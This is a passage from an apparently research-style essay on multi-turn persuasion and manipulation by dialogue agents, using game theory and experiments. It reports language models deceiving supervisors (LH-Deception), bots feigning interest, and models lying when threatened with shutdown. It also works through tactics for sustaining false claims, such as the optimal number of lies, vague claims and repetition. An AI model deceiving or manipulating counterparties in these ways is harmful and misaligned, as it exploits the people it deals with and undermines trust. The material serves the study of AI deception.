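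An agent can also use early turns to seem harmless. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a spy whom the target knows to be an adversary, but who may have a secret source of information. The spy leaves its information unused for a while to appear ignorant, and the target starts to act more openly. A selling agent could similarly learn a buyer's deadline early and not mention it until the two are settling the price.

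Low stakes at the start can also protect the counterparty, because an early betrayal does little harm and reveals a bad partner. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who are unsure of each other. They jointly set the stakes of their relationship and decide over time whether to cooperate or betray. Watson studies an equilibrium in which they start small, and shows that it is the only one that meets a strict condition on how the partners could renegotiate their plans.

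How well this works depends on how fast the stakes grow. For example, a bad partner might be able to betray once and take the current stake, in a relationship with a 10 percent chance of ending before each new round. If the stake starts at $10 and grows by 5 percent a round, waiting one round is worth $0.9 \times 10.50 = 9.45$ dollars, so the partner betrays at once. If the stake doubles each round, waiting is worth $18, so the partner cooperates until the stake stops growing.

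A manipulator benefits from small tests followed by a large jump in stakes, as in investment scams that start with small wins. A cautious counterparty should raise the stakes slowly, but starting small protects it only if it controls the pace.

### A limit on average belief

When the board knew exactly how a disloyal candidate would behave, good conduct that proved nothing earned no trust. A general rule lies behind this. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a bicycle is in good condition, and knows the seller's strategy, meaning what the seller would say in every situation. If the buyer expected to be 50 percent sure on average after the next message, they should be 50 percent sure already. Writing $\mu_t$ for the buyer's belief after turn $t$,

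$$E[\mu_{t+1} \mid \mu_t] = \mu_t, \quad \text{and so} \quad E[\mu_T] = \mu_0$$

for a conversation of any length $T$. A particular conversation can raise or lower the belief a great deal, but the possible rises and falls have to balance.

The seller can still change what people do. In an example from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor and a judge both think a defendant has a 30 percent chance of being guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He chooses how to investigate, the judge knows his choice, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the full result.

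Without an investigation the judge always acquits, and with one that reveals the whole truth she convicts 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor does better with a test that, out of 100 defendants, flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Half of those 60 are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts all 60. She knows that the other 40 are innocent. Her average belief in guilt is still $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.3$, but the conviction rate has gone from zero to 60 percent.

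The prosecutor's strategy works because the judge's decision changes abruptly at 50 percent. At 30 percent she would acquit anyway, so he loses nothing by lowering her belief in guilt to zero in some cases, and doing so lets him raise it to 50 percent in the others. She gets 70 percent of verdicts right with or without his investigation, so only he benefits. He has not deceived her, though, and her beliefs are correct given what she has seen, so his influence is not manipulation under the definition used here.

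Further turns could not push the conviction rate above 60 percent. If the judge convicts in a share $C$ of cases and needs a belief of at least $\hat{p}$ to do so, those cases contribute at least $C\hat{p}$ to her average belief, which has to equal the prior $p_0$. Therefore

$$C \le \frac{p_0}{\hat{p}} = \frac{0.3}{0.5} = 0.6$$

The number of messages does not appear in the formula, because the judge can treat a whole transcript as one signal. If she demanded 90 percent certainty, the limit would be 33 percent, barely more than the prosecutor would get by revealing everything.

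The rule is easy to misapply to experiments. It applies to the average belief over all the ways things might be, weighted by the person's own prior, while most persuasion studies use a fixed set of claims. For example, the judge's average belief in guilt rises from 30 to 50 percent among guilty defendants and falls to 21 percent among innocent ones. A rise in average belief over several turns therefore does not show that people were irrational, because they may have learned something true.

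Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor cannot hide a result he dislikes, but a seller in a chat usually can. This difference matters less if the buyer notices what is missing. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), a sender runs experiments and may withhold the results, but each disclosed result is labeled with the experiment that produced it. The sender can still do as well as the prosecutor, because the receiver's suspicion of silence takes the place of a law requiring disclosure. This holds provided that the sender can always run at least one experiment and that the receiver has some response to silence that the sender would not prefer to the normal outcome.

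Another difficulty is that listening takes time and effort, and the listener can leave. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2020) models a salesperson who produces evidence gradually and cannot promise what evidence will come next. In one equilibrium, persuasion collapses because the buyer expects too little information to be worth the wait. The salesperson then has to attempt a quick sale with minimal evidence, which confirms the buyer's expectation. If the buyer expects useful information instead, the salesperson has a reason to provide it. When talking and listening take almost no effort, the possible outcomes range from nearly full disclosure to nearly the prosecutor's result.

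In the equilibria that do lead to persuasion, the salesperson's pitch depends on how close the buyer is to buying. If the buyer is nearly convinced, the salesperson raises possible drawbacks that probably do not apply, and the buyer becomes more confident as each one is ruled out. If the buyer is very doubtful, the salesperson tries a feature that would be enough to convince them but will probably disappoint, and the buyer becomes less confident with each failure. So even a fully rational buyer can face a strategy that changes from turn to turn. However, the salesperson needs the turns only to produce evidence, and would do at least as well if it could deliver all the evidence at once.

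Researchers have begun to give language models strategies based on this theory. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), DeepSeek-V3.1 tried to persuade GPT-5 over three rounds. A version of the strategy in ordinary language had consistently high success across the rounds, which the paper attributes to trust built through narrative consistency. But because success was already high in the first round, this is weak evidence that earlier rounds helped later ones. Starting with a more formal version and then switching to ordinary language worked better than staying formal, but that could equally be because the later messages were better worded.

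### What the manipulator needs from the counterparty

A manipulator can beat the limit on average belief only if the counterparty misunderstands its strategy. Suppose a shop's agent has hundreds of reviews of a bicycle model. Good models get favourable reviews 70 percent of the time and bad ones 30 percent of the time, and the buyer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that this model is good. The agent quotes one favourable review per turn. A buyer who assumes the reviews are picked at random becomes 50 percent sure that the model is good after the first, 70 percent after the second and 84 percent after the third. A buyer who realises that the agent could find three favourable reviews of any bicycle stays at 30 percent.

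Yet the agent could have quoted all three reviews in one message with the same effect. Credulity makes manipulation possible, but it does not by itself make a conversation more effective than a letter. Extra turns need something more specific from the counterparty:

- Probing needs someone who answers candidly, without suspecting that the answer will affect the next offer, or who is too impatient to hold out.
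- Repetition needs someone who might say yes and does not leave.
- Trust-building needs someone who takes honesty over small matters as proof of honesty over large ones, and who lets the agent decide when the stakes go up.

The theory of belief does not cover erosion of resistance, because it holds the counterparty's standards fixed. If a tired judge starts to convict at 40 percent certainty, the highest conviction rate the prosecutor can achieve rises from 60 to 75 percent, although the judge's average belief in guilt is still 30 percent. An experiment that records only beliefs would not detect the change.

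Narrative consistency depends on a different departure from ideal reasoning. Bayes' rule gives the same final belief whatever order the evidence arrives in, so a perfect reasoner should give the claim that demand is high the same weight whether it comes in the seller's first message or its last. An early claim gains an advantage only if something happens between those messages. The buyer might forget that the claim came only from the seller, stop questioning it after basing other judgements on it, or have time to check it and find nothing wrong.

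## Is a conversation more persuasive than a single message?

The largest experiment on the question found that a conversation persuaded people more than a single message did.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with one of 19 language models, and then rated it again. The researchers instructed the models to argue for the position using one of eight strategies, picked at random. Conversations could last 2 to 10 turns, where a turn appears to mean a message and its reply. Participants could stop after two turns without losing their fee, but the average conversation lasted 7 turns and 9 minutes. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group that had no persuasive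 conversation.

In two of the experiments, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. The journal version of *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* reports that the message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved it 2.94 points further. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.60 more. The paper gives the conversation's advantage as 41 percent for GPT-4o and 52 percent for GPT-4.5, although 2.94 is 48 percent of 6.1. Either way, a message that takes about a minute to read had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a nine-minute conversation.

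When the researchers contacted participants again a month later, 36 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained in one set of conversations and 42 percent in another set on different issues.

### Why other studies found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) seems to contradict this result. It pooled 12 results from seven studies and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between eight one-shot conditions and four interactive ones (p = .525). However, its list of studies shows seven one-shot conditions and five interactive ones.

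However, each of the 12 results measures how AI performed relative to human persuaders, so the test shows whether the gap between AI and humans depends on the format. Suppose both move opinion by 6 points with a single message and by 9 points in a conversation. Conversation is then 50 percent more persuasive, but the meta-analysis would show no effect of format because the gap is zero in both cases.

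The meta-analysis also had little chance of separating the effect of format from the effect of model, because none of the interactive studies used a GPT-3 model and none of the one-shot studies used Claude. When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for model and subject together, interactive formats did significantly better, but they fitted six coefficients to 12 results and warn of possible overfitting. It therefore provides little evidence for or against an advantage of conversation.

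Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, compared the two formats directly. They asked 200 people five yes-or-no questions in Hebrew about Israeli policy, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat. Fifty of them then discussed the questions on Telegram with a GPT-4 bot, and another 50 read one paragraph per question from a similar bot. The other 100 had human partners. People changed 48 of 250 answers (19.2 percent) after chatting with the bot and 46 of 250 (18.4 percent) after reading the paragraphs.

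These figures count changes in any direction, including away from the bot's opinion. No group answered the questions twice without reading or chatting in between, so some changes may not have come from persuasion. The study was also too small to reliably detect a moderate difference. If chatting were 41 percent more effective than reading, changing about 26 percent of answers, an experiment of this size would have had only about an even chance of detecting the difference. Havin and Kleinman also interpret their Bayesian tests as support for no difference, but those tests use the same small sample.

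How many people would be enough? To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ points between two groups, a study needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people in each group, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the final ratings after adjusting for the initial ones. If $\sigma$ is 20 points, detecting a 3-point advantage takes about 700 people per group.

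A medical trial with about 220 people per group came closer to a fair comparison. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) recruited 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened for colorectal cancer. One group read a GPT-4.1 message tailored to details such as their age and gender. Another group talked with a GPT-4.1 chatbot instructed to use motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people put their own reasons for change into words. The researchers tried to match the two formats for length and required participants to spend at least three minutes on either one.

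Compared with a neutral short story, the chatbot raised people's intention to take a stool test by 13.8 points out of 100, and the message raised it by 12.9. The difference was not significant, but Sehgal and colleagues could not establish that the formats were equally effective. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had found an advantage of about 3 points for conversation. That falls within the 90 percent confidence interval for the chatbot's advantage on stool tests (-3.1 to 4.8 points) but outside the interval for colonoscopy (-4.5 to 1.9).

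Sample size therefore explains only part of the disagreement. The political experiments compared a nine-minute conversation with a 200-word message, while people in the screening trial spent at least three minutes with a message meant to match the chatbot in length. Much of a conversation's benefit might come from the additional material it provides, which would reduce its advantage over a fuller message. But the trial also differed in subject and chatbot style, and its chatbot users knew they were talking to an AI, while its readers did not know where their message came from.

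Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports on further experiments in which deep conversations with bots did not seem to work better than a single basic argument. So the advantage of conversation is well supported for the comparison in the largest study, but it doesn't appear in every experiment.

### What does the advantage consist of?

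A conversation contains more words than a 200-word message, takes more time, and lets the agent respond to what the person writes. Only the last difference is interaction, which an agent needs to probe someone or adapt its pressure to them.

The political experiments offer some evidence on adaptation. In some conversations, the researchers gave the model information about the participant beforehand, such as their initial rating and their explanation of it. In others, they also used this information to train the model or choose its replies. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points across all the methods. This figure may understate the effect of adaptation, because a model without this information could still learn a participant's reasons from the conversation.

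One of the eight strategies, deep canvassing, had the model draw out the person's views before making any arguments. It was the closest of the eight to probing, and it did significantly worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. The best strategy, supplying plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction.

Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that strategies producing more claims were generally more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per claim. The claims did not have to be true. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when its instructions emphasised information, but only 62 percent of them were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. However, telling a model to invent its information made its claims less accurate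 without making it significantly more persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that varied the quantity of text directly. The researchers, supported by the UK AI Security Institute, analysed 18,978 conversations. AI systems competed with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite competitive debaters who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

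The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. They could practise against the AI and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their conversations had shifted opinion, and what the AI would have written at any point. Coaching improved their results by only 1.0 point, which was not significant, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

The coached debaters did match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. Normally the AI replied within a second and wrote 294 words at a time. The restricted version took 92 seconds and wrote 55 words, about the same as a debater. Its effect was equal to the coached debaters' (95 percent interval for the difference, -1.7 to 1.6 points) and 4.2 points smaller than the unrestricted AI's. Both versions had conversations of about 6.5 turns, again counting a message and its reply as one, so the smaller effect did not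 come from having fewer turns. The restricted version made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

This suggests that the AI's advantage came more from the quantity of information it gave than from staged tactics. If it had been persuading people by probing them and escalating at the right moment, it should have kept much of its advantage over the debaters when its messages were shorter but the number of turns was the same. Human persuaders also gained nothing from relying on stories, the other person's values or open questions instead of facts.

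However, the restriction changed speed as well as quantity. People who waited a minute and a half for each reply enjoyed the conversation less and had more time to think of objections. The experiment had no group that read a single message, so it shows why one conversation was more persuasive than another, but conversations may be more persuasive than single messages for a different reason.

Rough calculations leave it uncertain whether additional claims explain GPT-4o's 2.94-point advantage in conversation over its single message. At 0.30 points per claim, the advantage would require about ten additional claims, but the average conversation in the political experiments contained only 5.6 claims in total. In the debater study, however, persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so the first few counted most. An increase from 12 claims to 37 was associated with a gain of 4.2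 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. At that rate, a conversation with twice as many claims as the message would gain nearly the whole advantage.

Another result from the political experiments suggests that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. At each turn, the researchers had open-source models draft at least 12 replies, and a separately trained model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive given the conversation so far. This added 2.32 points but only 1.15 claims. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 points. The chosen replies may have suited the person better, or they may just have been better written, in which case they would also have worked in a single message.

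### An experiment to separate words, time and interaction

Four groups would be enough to tell most of these explanations apart:

| Group | Amount of text | Person writes replies | Text responds to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short message | 200 words | No | No |
| Long message | Same as a conversation | No | No |
| Instalments | Same as a conversation | Yes | No |
| Conversation | Full conversation | Yes | Yes |

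Researchers would run the conversations first, then pair each participant with a reader who had a similar initial opinion on the same issue. A model would rewrite the agent's side of the conversation as one continuous text, keeping its claims and length, and the reader would spend as long on it as the conversation had taken. People in the instalments group would receive the same text in pieces and write something after each piece, but what they wrote would not change the next piece.

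If the long message persuaded people more than the short one, the cause would be the additional words and time. A further gain from the instalments would come from spreading the material out or from having people write. Only a further gain from the full conversation would show that responding to the person helps. Even that gain could be misleading, because people may notice that the instalments aren't responses to them and resent it, which would make the conversation look more persuasive than it is. To separate the effect of words from that of time, the researchers could add a group that reads the short message and then has to spend nine minutes thinking about it.

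The differences could be small. With a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a gap of 1.5 points requires about 2,800 people per group, or around 11,000 for the four groups in the table. That sample is large for a persuasion study but much smaller than those in the political experiments. Collecting ratings after each turn could also show when opinions change.

### Do the findings apply to actions and speech?

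Changing what people do may require something other than a large number of facts. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models spend about seven minutes trying to persuade people to sign real petitions. The share who signed was higher than among people who had a neutral chat, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

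The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not win the most signatures. In the second experiment, presenting facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for signing, which it raised by 16.2 points. Leading people from shared values through increasingly specific commitments to a pledge raised signing by 20.6 points, and letting the model combine all the techniques raised it by 23.7.

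Staged tactics may be better at getting people to act than at changing their opinions, although the eight strategies differed little in their effect on signing. The AI also won signatures mostly from people who already supported the cause, who may have needed to be asked more than to be convinced. Hackenburg and colleagues did not include a group that read a single message, so they cannot tell whether a conversation was necessary.

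In one test in the debater study, participants could donate any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence over a neutral chat, while the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. The AI's instructions were to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, so the right kind of information may still influence actions. But Hackenburg and colleagues did not repeat the test with an AI limited to human speed and length, so it is unknown how much the quantity of information mattered.

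These effects faded. When the researchers offered people a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect on donations. In the experiments on political opinion, an initial AI effect of 12.9 points shrank to 1.9 after five to ten months. The people in these studies mostly had brief, separate conversations, but an eight-week field experiment has tested longer contact.

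Spoken conversation can change opinions too, even when the AI has no instructions to persuade. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The study had 616 participants, including a control group who only recorded their own views. When the model had instructions to hold the position "not far enough", opinions moved 0.96 points towards it on a 0-to-10 scale. They moved 0.38 points towards "too far" when the model had instructions to hold that position, and 0.37 points towards "not far enough" when it had no assigned position.

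The model flattered or accommodated people in nearly every conversation. When the model was more sycophantic, people felt more strongly that it agreed with them and was persuasive, but they did not change their opinions more. Since the researchers did not vary sycophancy at random, it may still have had some effect.

Speech also limits how much an AI can say. The spoken conversations averaged about 1,300 words, while the unrestricted AI in the debater study typed around 1,900 words itself in a typical conversation. If quantity is the main source of its advantage, an AI should lose part of its lead over human persuaders when both talk at the same speed. Frantzi and colleagues did not test this, since they had no human persuaders and no text group.

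## How does an agent set up a claim early and rely on it later?

The persuasion experiments counted the claims in a conversation but did not vary when the agent made them. The narrative consistency hypothesis implies that timing matters. When the bicycle seller first mentions high demand, the claim has no immediate effect on the buyer, so they reply about the price without disputing it, and the conversation continues as though the claim were settled. When the seller later cites demand as its reason for refusing an offer, the buyer can dispute it only by returning to a claim they have already accepted.

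This account assumes that a claim becomes more credible between its first mention and its use, and that a buyer will trust a consistent story.

### Repetition and belief

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have met it before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. In a typical experiment, participants read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, then rate how true those statements and some new ones are. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. After correcting for small studies with weak results that had apparently gone unpublished, they found that repetition raised ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. If buyers rated the claim about demand from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of that size would raise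 their ratings by about 7 points.

The usual explanation for why repetition makes a claim more believable is that a repeated statement is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for truth. This can happen even when the claim conflicts with their views, as the title of *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* indicates. Another explanation is that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions. On that view, the repeated statements have to agree in meaning, so repetition would help a liar who kept to one story but not the buyer in EvoEmo, whose claims about what it could afford kept changing.

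The illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes a statement seem truer, is fast enough to occur within one conversation. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* cites evidence of it when repetitions are only minutes apart. The paper also cites evidence of it for opinions and customer testimonials, although most studies use trivia. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people statements up to 27 times and found that statements seemed truer the more often they were repeated.

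Ye and colleagues found that the size of the effect also depended on the task people had when they first encountered a statement. They suggest that prompting people to judge a statement's truth straight away could reduce the later influence of repetition. A seller that mentions demand before the buyer has anything at stake gives the buyer little reason to judge whether the claim is true.

However, a buyer knows that a seller wants a high price, whereas people reading a list of trivia have no such reason to suspect they are being misled. The illusory truth effect also comes from repeating a claim rather than from making it early, and an advertisement can repeat a claim too. So the effect may make a planted claim more believable without giving a conversation any advantage over a long letter.

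### Consistency is weak evidence of honesty

People can tell lies from truths by a speaker's behaviour only 54 percent of the time, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews*. According to *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, both laypeople and professionals assume that an inconsistent story is a sign of deceit. A consistent story may therefore reassure them.

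A consistent story should not reassure a listener much. In earlier studies of repeated interviews, liars were no less consistent than people telling the truth. Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, attribute this to liars repeating what they said before. Honest people forget some details and remember others later. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* describes an experiment by Gilbert and Fisher in which people recalled the same event twice. Details that appeared in both accounts were 95 percent accurate, those that appeared only in the second were 87 percent accurate, and those that contradicted the other account were 49 percent accurate. A listener therefore has good reason to be suspicious of a contradiction but little reason to be suspicious of a new detail.

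A language model can repeat its earlier claims from the transcript without having to remember them, so consistency is even weaker evidence of honesty in a dialogue agent than in a person.

### Feigned interest in 2017

The negotiation bots in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) learned a related trick, feigning interest. They were small neural networks trained to divide books, hats and balls with a partner. The items were worth 10 points in total to each side, but the sides valued individual items differently and could not see each other's values.

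The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. The strongest version then trained on the points it won. Before each message, it drafted ten candidates, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the one with the highest average score.

In one published negotiation, two hats were worth 5 points each to the bot, while the four books and the ball were worth nothing to it. The bot first offered the ball in return for everything else. When the person refused, it asked for just the hats and let the person have the rest, which made giving up the books look like a concession. The bot scored 10 points and the person scored 6.

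Lewis and colleagues report many cases like this, without giving a count, and stress that nobody designed the bots to deceive. The bot could find the concession by simulating the conversation again at its second message, so it did not need to remember a plan. The person might also have accepted the same division as an opening offer, so the example does not show that the feigned interest helped.

Hard bargaining also led to fewer deals with people. The strongest bot averaged 8.3 points against a bot that only imitated people. Against real people, it averaged 8.0 points when there was a deal, but only 57 percent of its negotiations ended in one, compared with 77 percent for the imitator. When failed talks are counted as zero, the strongest bot averaged 4.6 points against people and the imitator averaged 4.7.

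### Deception over fourteen tasks

The 2017 bots had to keep up a pretence for only a few messages. *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a much longer relationship, in which one model worked through 14 consulting tasks for a start-up, with later tasks building on earlier ones. A second model, GPT-5-mini, played its supervisor and could ask for up to three attempts at each task. After each attempt, the supervisor gave feedback and updated its trust in the worker on a scale from -1 to 1, starting from zero.

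About half the tasks came with an event that put pressure on the worker, such as missing data or an investor's deadline. When all the tasks were over, GPT-5 read the whole history and marked each attempt as deceptive or not. Its verdicts agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 155 attempts. Xu and colleagues ran 11 models from 2024 and 2025 through the simulation 20 times each:

| Model | Deceptive attempts | Supervisor's average trust |
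|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21% | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 0.46 |
| Grok 4 | 30% | 0.25 |
| o4-mini | 31% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 34% | -0.21 |
| o3 | 41% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 58% | -0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 64% | -0.75 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 65% | -0.68 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76% | -0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79% | -0.90 |

The more deceptive models lost a great deal of trust, and the correlation between the two columns is about -0.8. This suggests that false claims do not simply become shared ground.

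Unlike the bicycle buyer, though, the supervisor kept the last seven exchanges word for word, along with summaries of older ones and the project files. Its instructions described several forms of deception and required it to treat repeated misrepresentation as a serious breach, so the fall in trust was partly built into the simulation. The result shows that a long series of falsehoods reduces trust when the counterparty keeps records and checks them, but it doesn't show what happens when the counterparty misses the lies. gpt-oss-120b was marked as deceptive more often than GPT-4o but lost far less trust, perhaps because the supervisor noticed fewer of its falsehoods.

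Models that needed more attempts also deceived more often, with a correlation of 0.72. A model needed more attempts when the supervisor rejected its work, and Xu and colleagues interpret the extra attempts as a sign of weaker ability, so the correlation does not mean that long contact made the models deceptive.

Xu and colleagues also describe "chains of deception", in which a model gradually departs from its instructions and eventually invents information. In their main example, Qwen3-235B cites files from earlier tasks without saying where they came from, and the supervisor praises its work. In the next task, under pressure from the company's board, the model attributes 33 percent of customer losses to a particular cause and cites a file that does not contain the figure.

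This is weak support for narrative consistency, because the invented figure doesn't depend on the earlier citations. It may also not be a lie, since a model can invent a statistic by mistake. The auditor had instructions to require a plausible intent to mislead, but Xu and colleagues treated falsehoods connected with a pressure event as strategic. They illustrate the chains with individual cases and don't report how common the chains are.

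The simulation gives clearer evidence that a long record helps expose deception. The auditor marked 51 percent of GPT-4o's attempts as deceptive when it saw only the step after each event, and 64 percent when it saw the whole history. The average increase for the four models compared this way was 7 percentage points.

### Can a model keep a false story straight?

A model can easily repeat a claim, but a buyer may ask about the facts behind it. If the seller says other people want the bicycle, the buyer can ask how many and what they offered. A human liar might have worked out the answers beforehand, but a model without private notes has to invent them as it writes its reply.

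In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested models on a version of twenty questions. They told each model to secretly choose one of ten numbers or objects and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After every turn, they asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, which item it had chosen. The answer changed at least once in 94 to 100 percent of games, depending on the model. In the number game, GPT-4o's answer changed on 43 percent of turns, yet none of its games contained a contradiction that the other player could have seen.

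Luo and colleagues describe this as a drift in the model's internal beliefs. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the model had no belief that could drift, because an instruction to choose secretly does not make a model settle on an item. Shkolnikov instead wrote a secret choice into the instructions for two newer models. When asked for the choice later, they gave it about 99.9 percent of the probability, and the drift fell to almost zero. In a separate test that asked for the value of the secret item, both models answered correctly in all 160 cases.

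The Hangman experiments of Baldelli and colleagues fit this explanation. Without private notes, models kept to one secret in only 2 to 26 percent of games, while the best model with notes did so in every game of Hangman. But even with notes, Qwen3-32B stayed consistent in at most 20 percent of conversations when it played a patient with a hidden illness.

A model can also contradict a choice it has written down. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) required models to record their chosen object in every reply. The researchers then copied the conversation and asked each copy about a different object, so that an honest model would say yes in exactly one copy. Under neutral rules, no model denied every object. When the instructions said that losing meant being shut down, Qwen-3-235B denied every object in 42 percent of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27 percent, while GPT-4o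 never did. Each denial was consistent with the earlier answers in its own copy, and only comparing the copies revealed the falsehood.

A dialogue agent can keep a false story consistent as long as the story is written somewhere the agent will read again. An operator can put the details in the agent's instructions. If the instructions leave out a detail, the agent has to improvise it and then avoid contradicting it later in the conversation. An agent that runs a scam for a week also needs a memory system.

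### Conversation can change the model too

A long conversation can also change the views a model states. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and safety questions, put them through ten rounds of discussion, and asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 55 percent of cases after a debate with another model, and in 73 percent after the other model tried to persuade it with information. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its position less often, in 25 and 27 percent of cases respectively.

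In Geng and colleagues' experiment, the models' stated positions moved mostly in the early rounds, but the actions they chose kept changing as the conversation grew longer. A manipulator that wants an AI system to act, such as a seller facing an AI buyer, may therefore benefit from extra turns even after the system's stated opinion has stopped changing. But the experiment used safety questions on which the two models already disagreed, and the persuaders argued openly. It also did not test whether a claim works better when the agent makes it early.

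The same pliability could also make the manipulator lose track of its own aim. To measure this kind of drift, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, compared the word predictions of three smaller models with those of GPT-4.1, their standard for staying on goal. In simulated shopping and flight-booking conversations, the gap levelled off instead of growing with every turn, and restating the goal at the fourth and seventh turns generally reduced it. A selling agent whose instructions include its aim gets such a reminder at every turn.

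### When does another claim expose the lie?

Each new false claim can make the story more convincing, but it also gives the counterparty another claim to check. In the political experiments, GPT-4o made roughly ten inaccurate claims per conversation when its instructions emphasised information. If a listener had a 5 percent chance of catching each one, the chance of catching at least one would be $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 percent.

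Whether the extra claims are worthwhile depends on how much they add and what happens to a liar who gets caught. Suppose an honest seller would make a profit of $100. One false claim adds $15 to the price, and each further one adds half as much as the one before. The buyer has a chance $q$ of catching each claim, and walks away after catching any of them. With $n$ false claims, the seller's average profit is

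$$(1-q)^n \left[100 + 30\,(1 - 0.5^n)\right]$$

If $q$ is 5 percent, the seller does best with two false claims, which bring in about $111. With five false claims, it makes slightly less than it would by being honest. If $q$ is 1 percent, it does best with four. A long false story helps the seller when the counterparty rarely checks claims, but hurts it when the counterparty keeps a record of them.

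Repeating an old claim is safer for the agent than adding a new one, because it gives the counterparty nothing new to check. Repetition may also make the claim feel truer. Vague claims are safer than specific ones. "Demand has been high" is harder to disprove than "a man from the next street offered $395 yesterday."

Models may already respond to what the other side knows. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, each model played a trading system that had acted on an insider tip, and a manager asked whether it had received private information. When the manager did not already know the truth, the preference for a false denial was 33 percentage points higher in one model and 13 points higher in the other. The effect depended heavily on wording, shrinking to 8 points and 1 point with negatively framed questions.

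A counterparty can make lying harder by asking for details that the liar has not prepared. In an interview designed on this principle, Masip and colleagues asked specific questions about a person's alibi, demanded quick answers, and repeated the interview a week later without warning. The time pressure and the delay would not make lying harder for a language model that still has the transcript. But a buyer could open a separate chat with the same seller's agent and again ask how many people had enquired. Unless the agent has the number in its instructions or stored notes, it will have to invent one again, and the two answers may differ.

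## How does an agent test its counterparty and escalate?

A seller can make the same false claim about demand to every buyer, but it has to learn something about each one to decide which to press and how hard. Researchers call several ways of doing this "probing", and they reveal different things in a price negotiation.

The seller can ask a question, such as whether the buyer needs the bicycle this week. An honest answer reveals a deadline that the buyer's bids would not. But the buyer can lie without penalty, and the question may make them wary.

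The seller can also learn about the buyer from replies to messages that didn't ask for information. If a buyer raises their bid from $300 to $340 after the seller concedes only $10, the buyer can probably pay more. Inferring this takes no extra turn and doesn't alert the buyer, but a buyer who has already reached their limit could make the same bids.

Finally, the seller can test the buyer with a small request, such as a $10 deposit to hold the bicycle until the evening. People who are only browsing may say they are interested, but they are less likely to hand over $10. Unlike a question, though, a deposit gives the buyer a new reason to complete the purchase. If they later accept a high price, the seller can't tell whether they were already keen or became keen because they had paid the deposit.

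### A game that rewards questions

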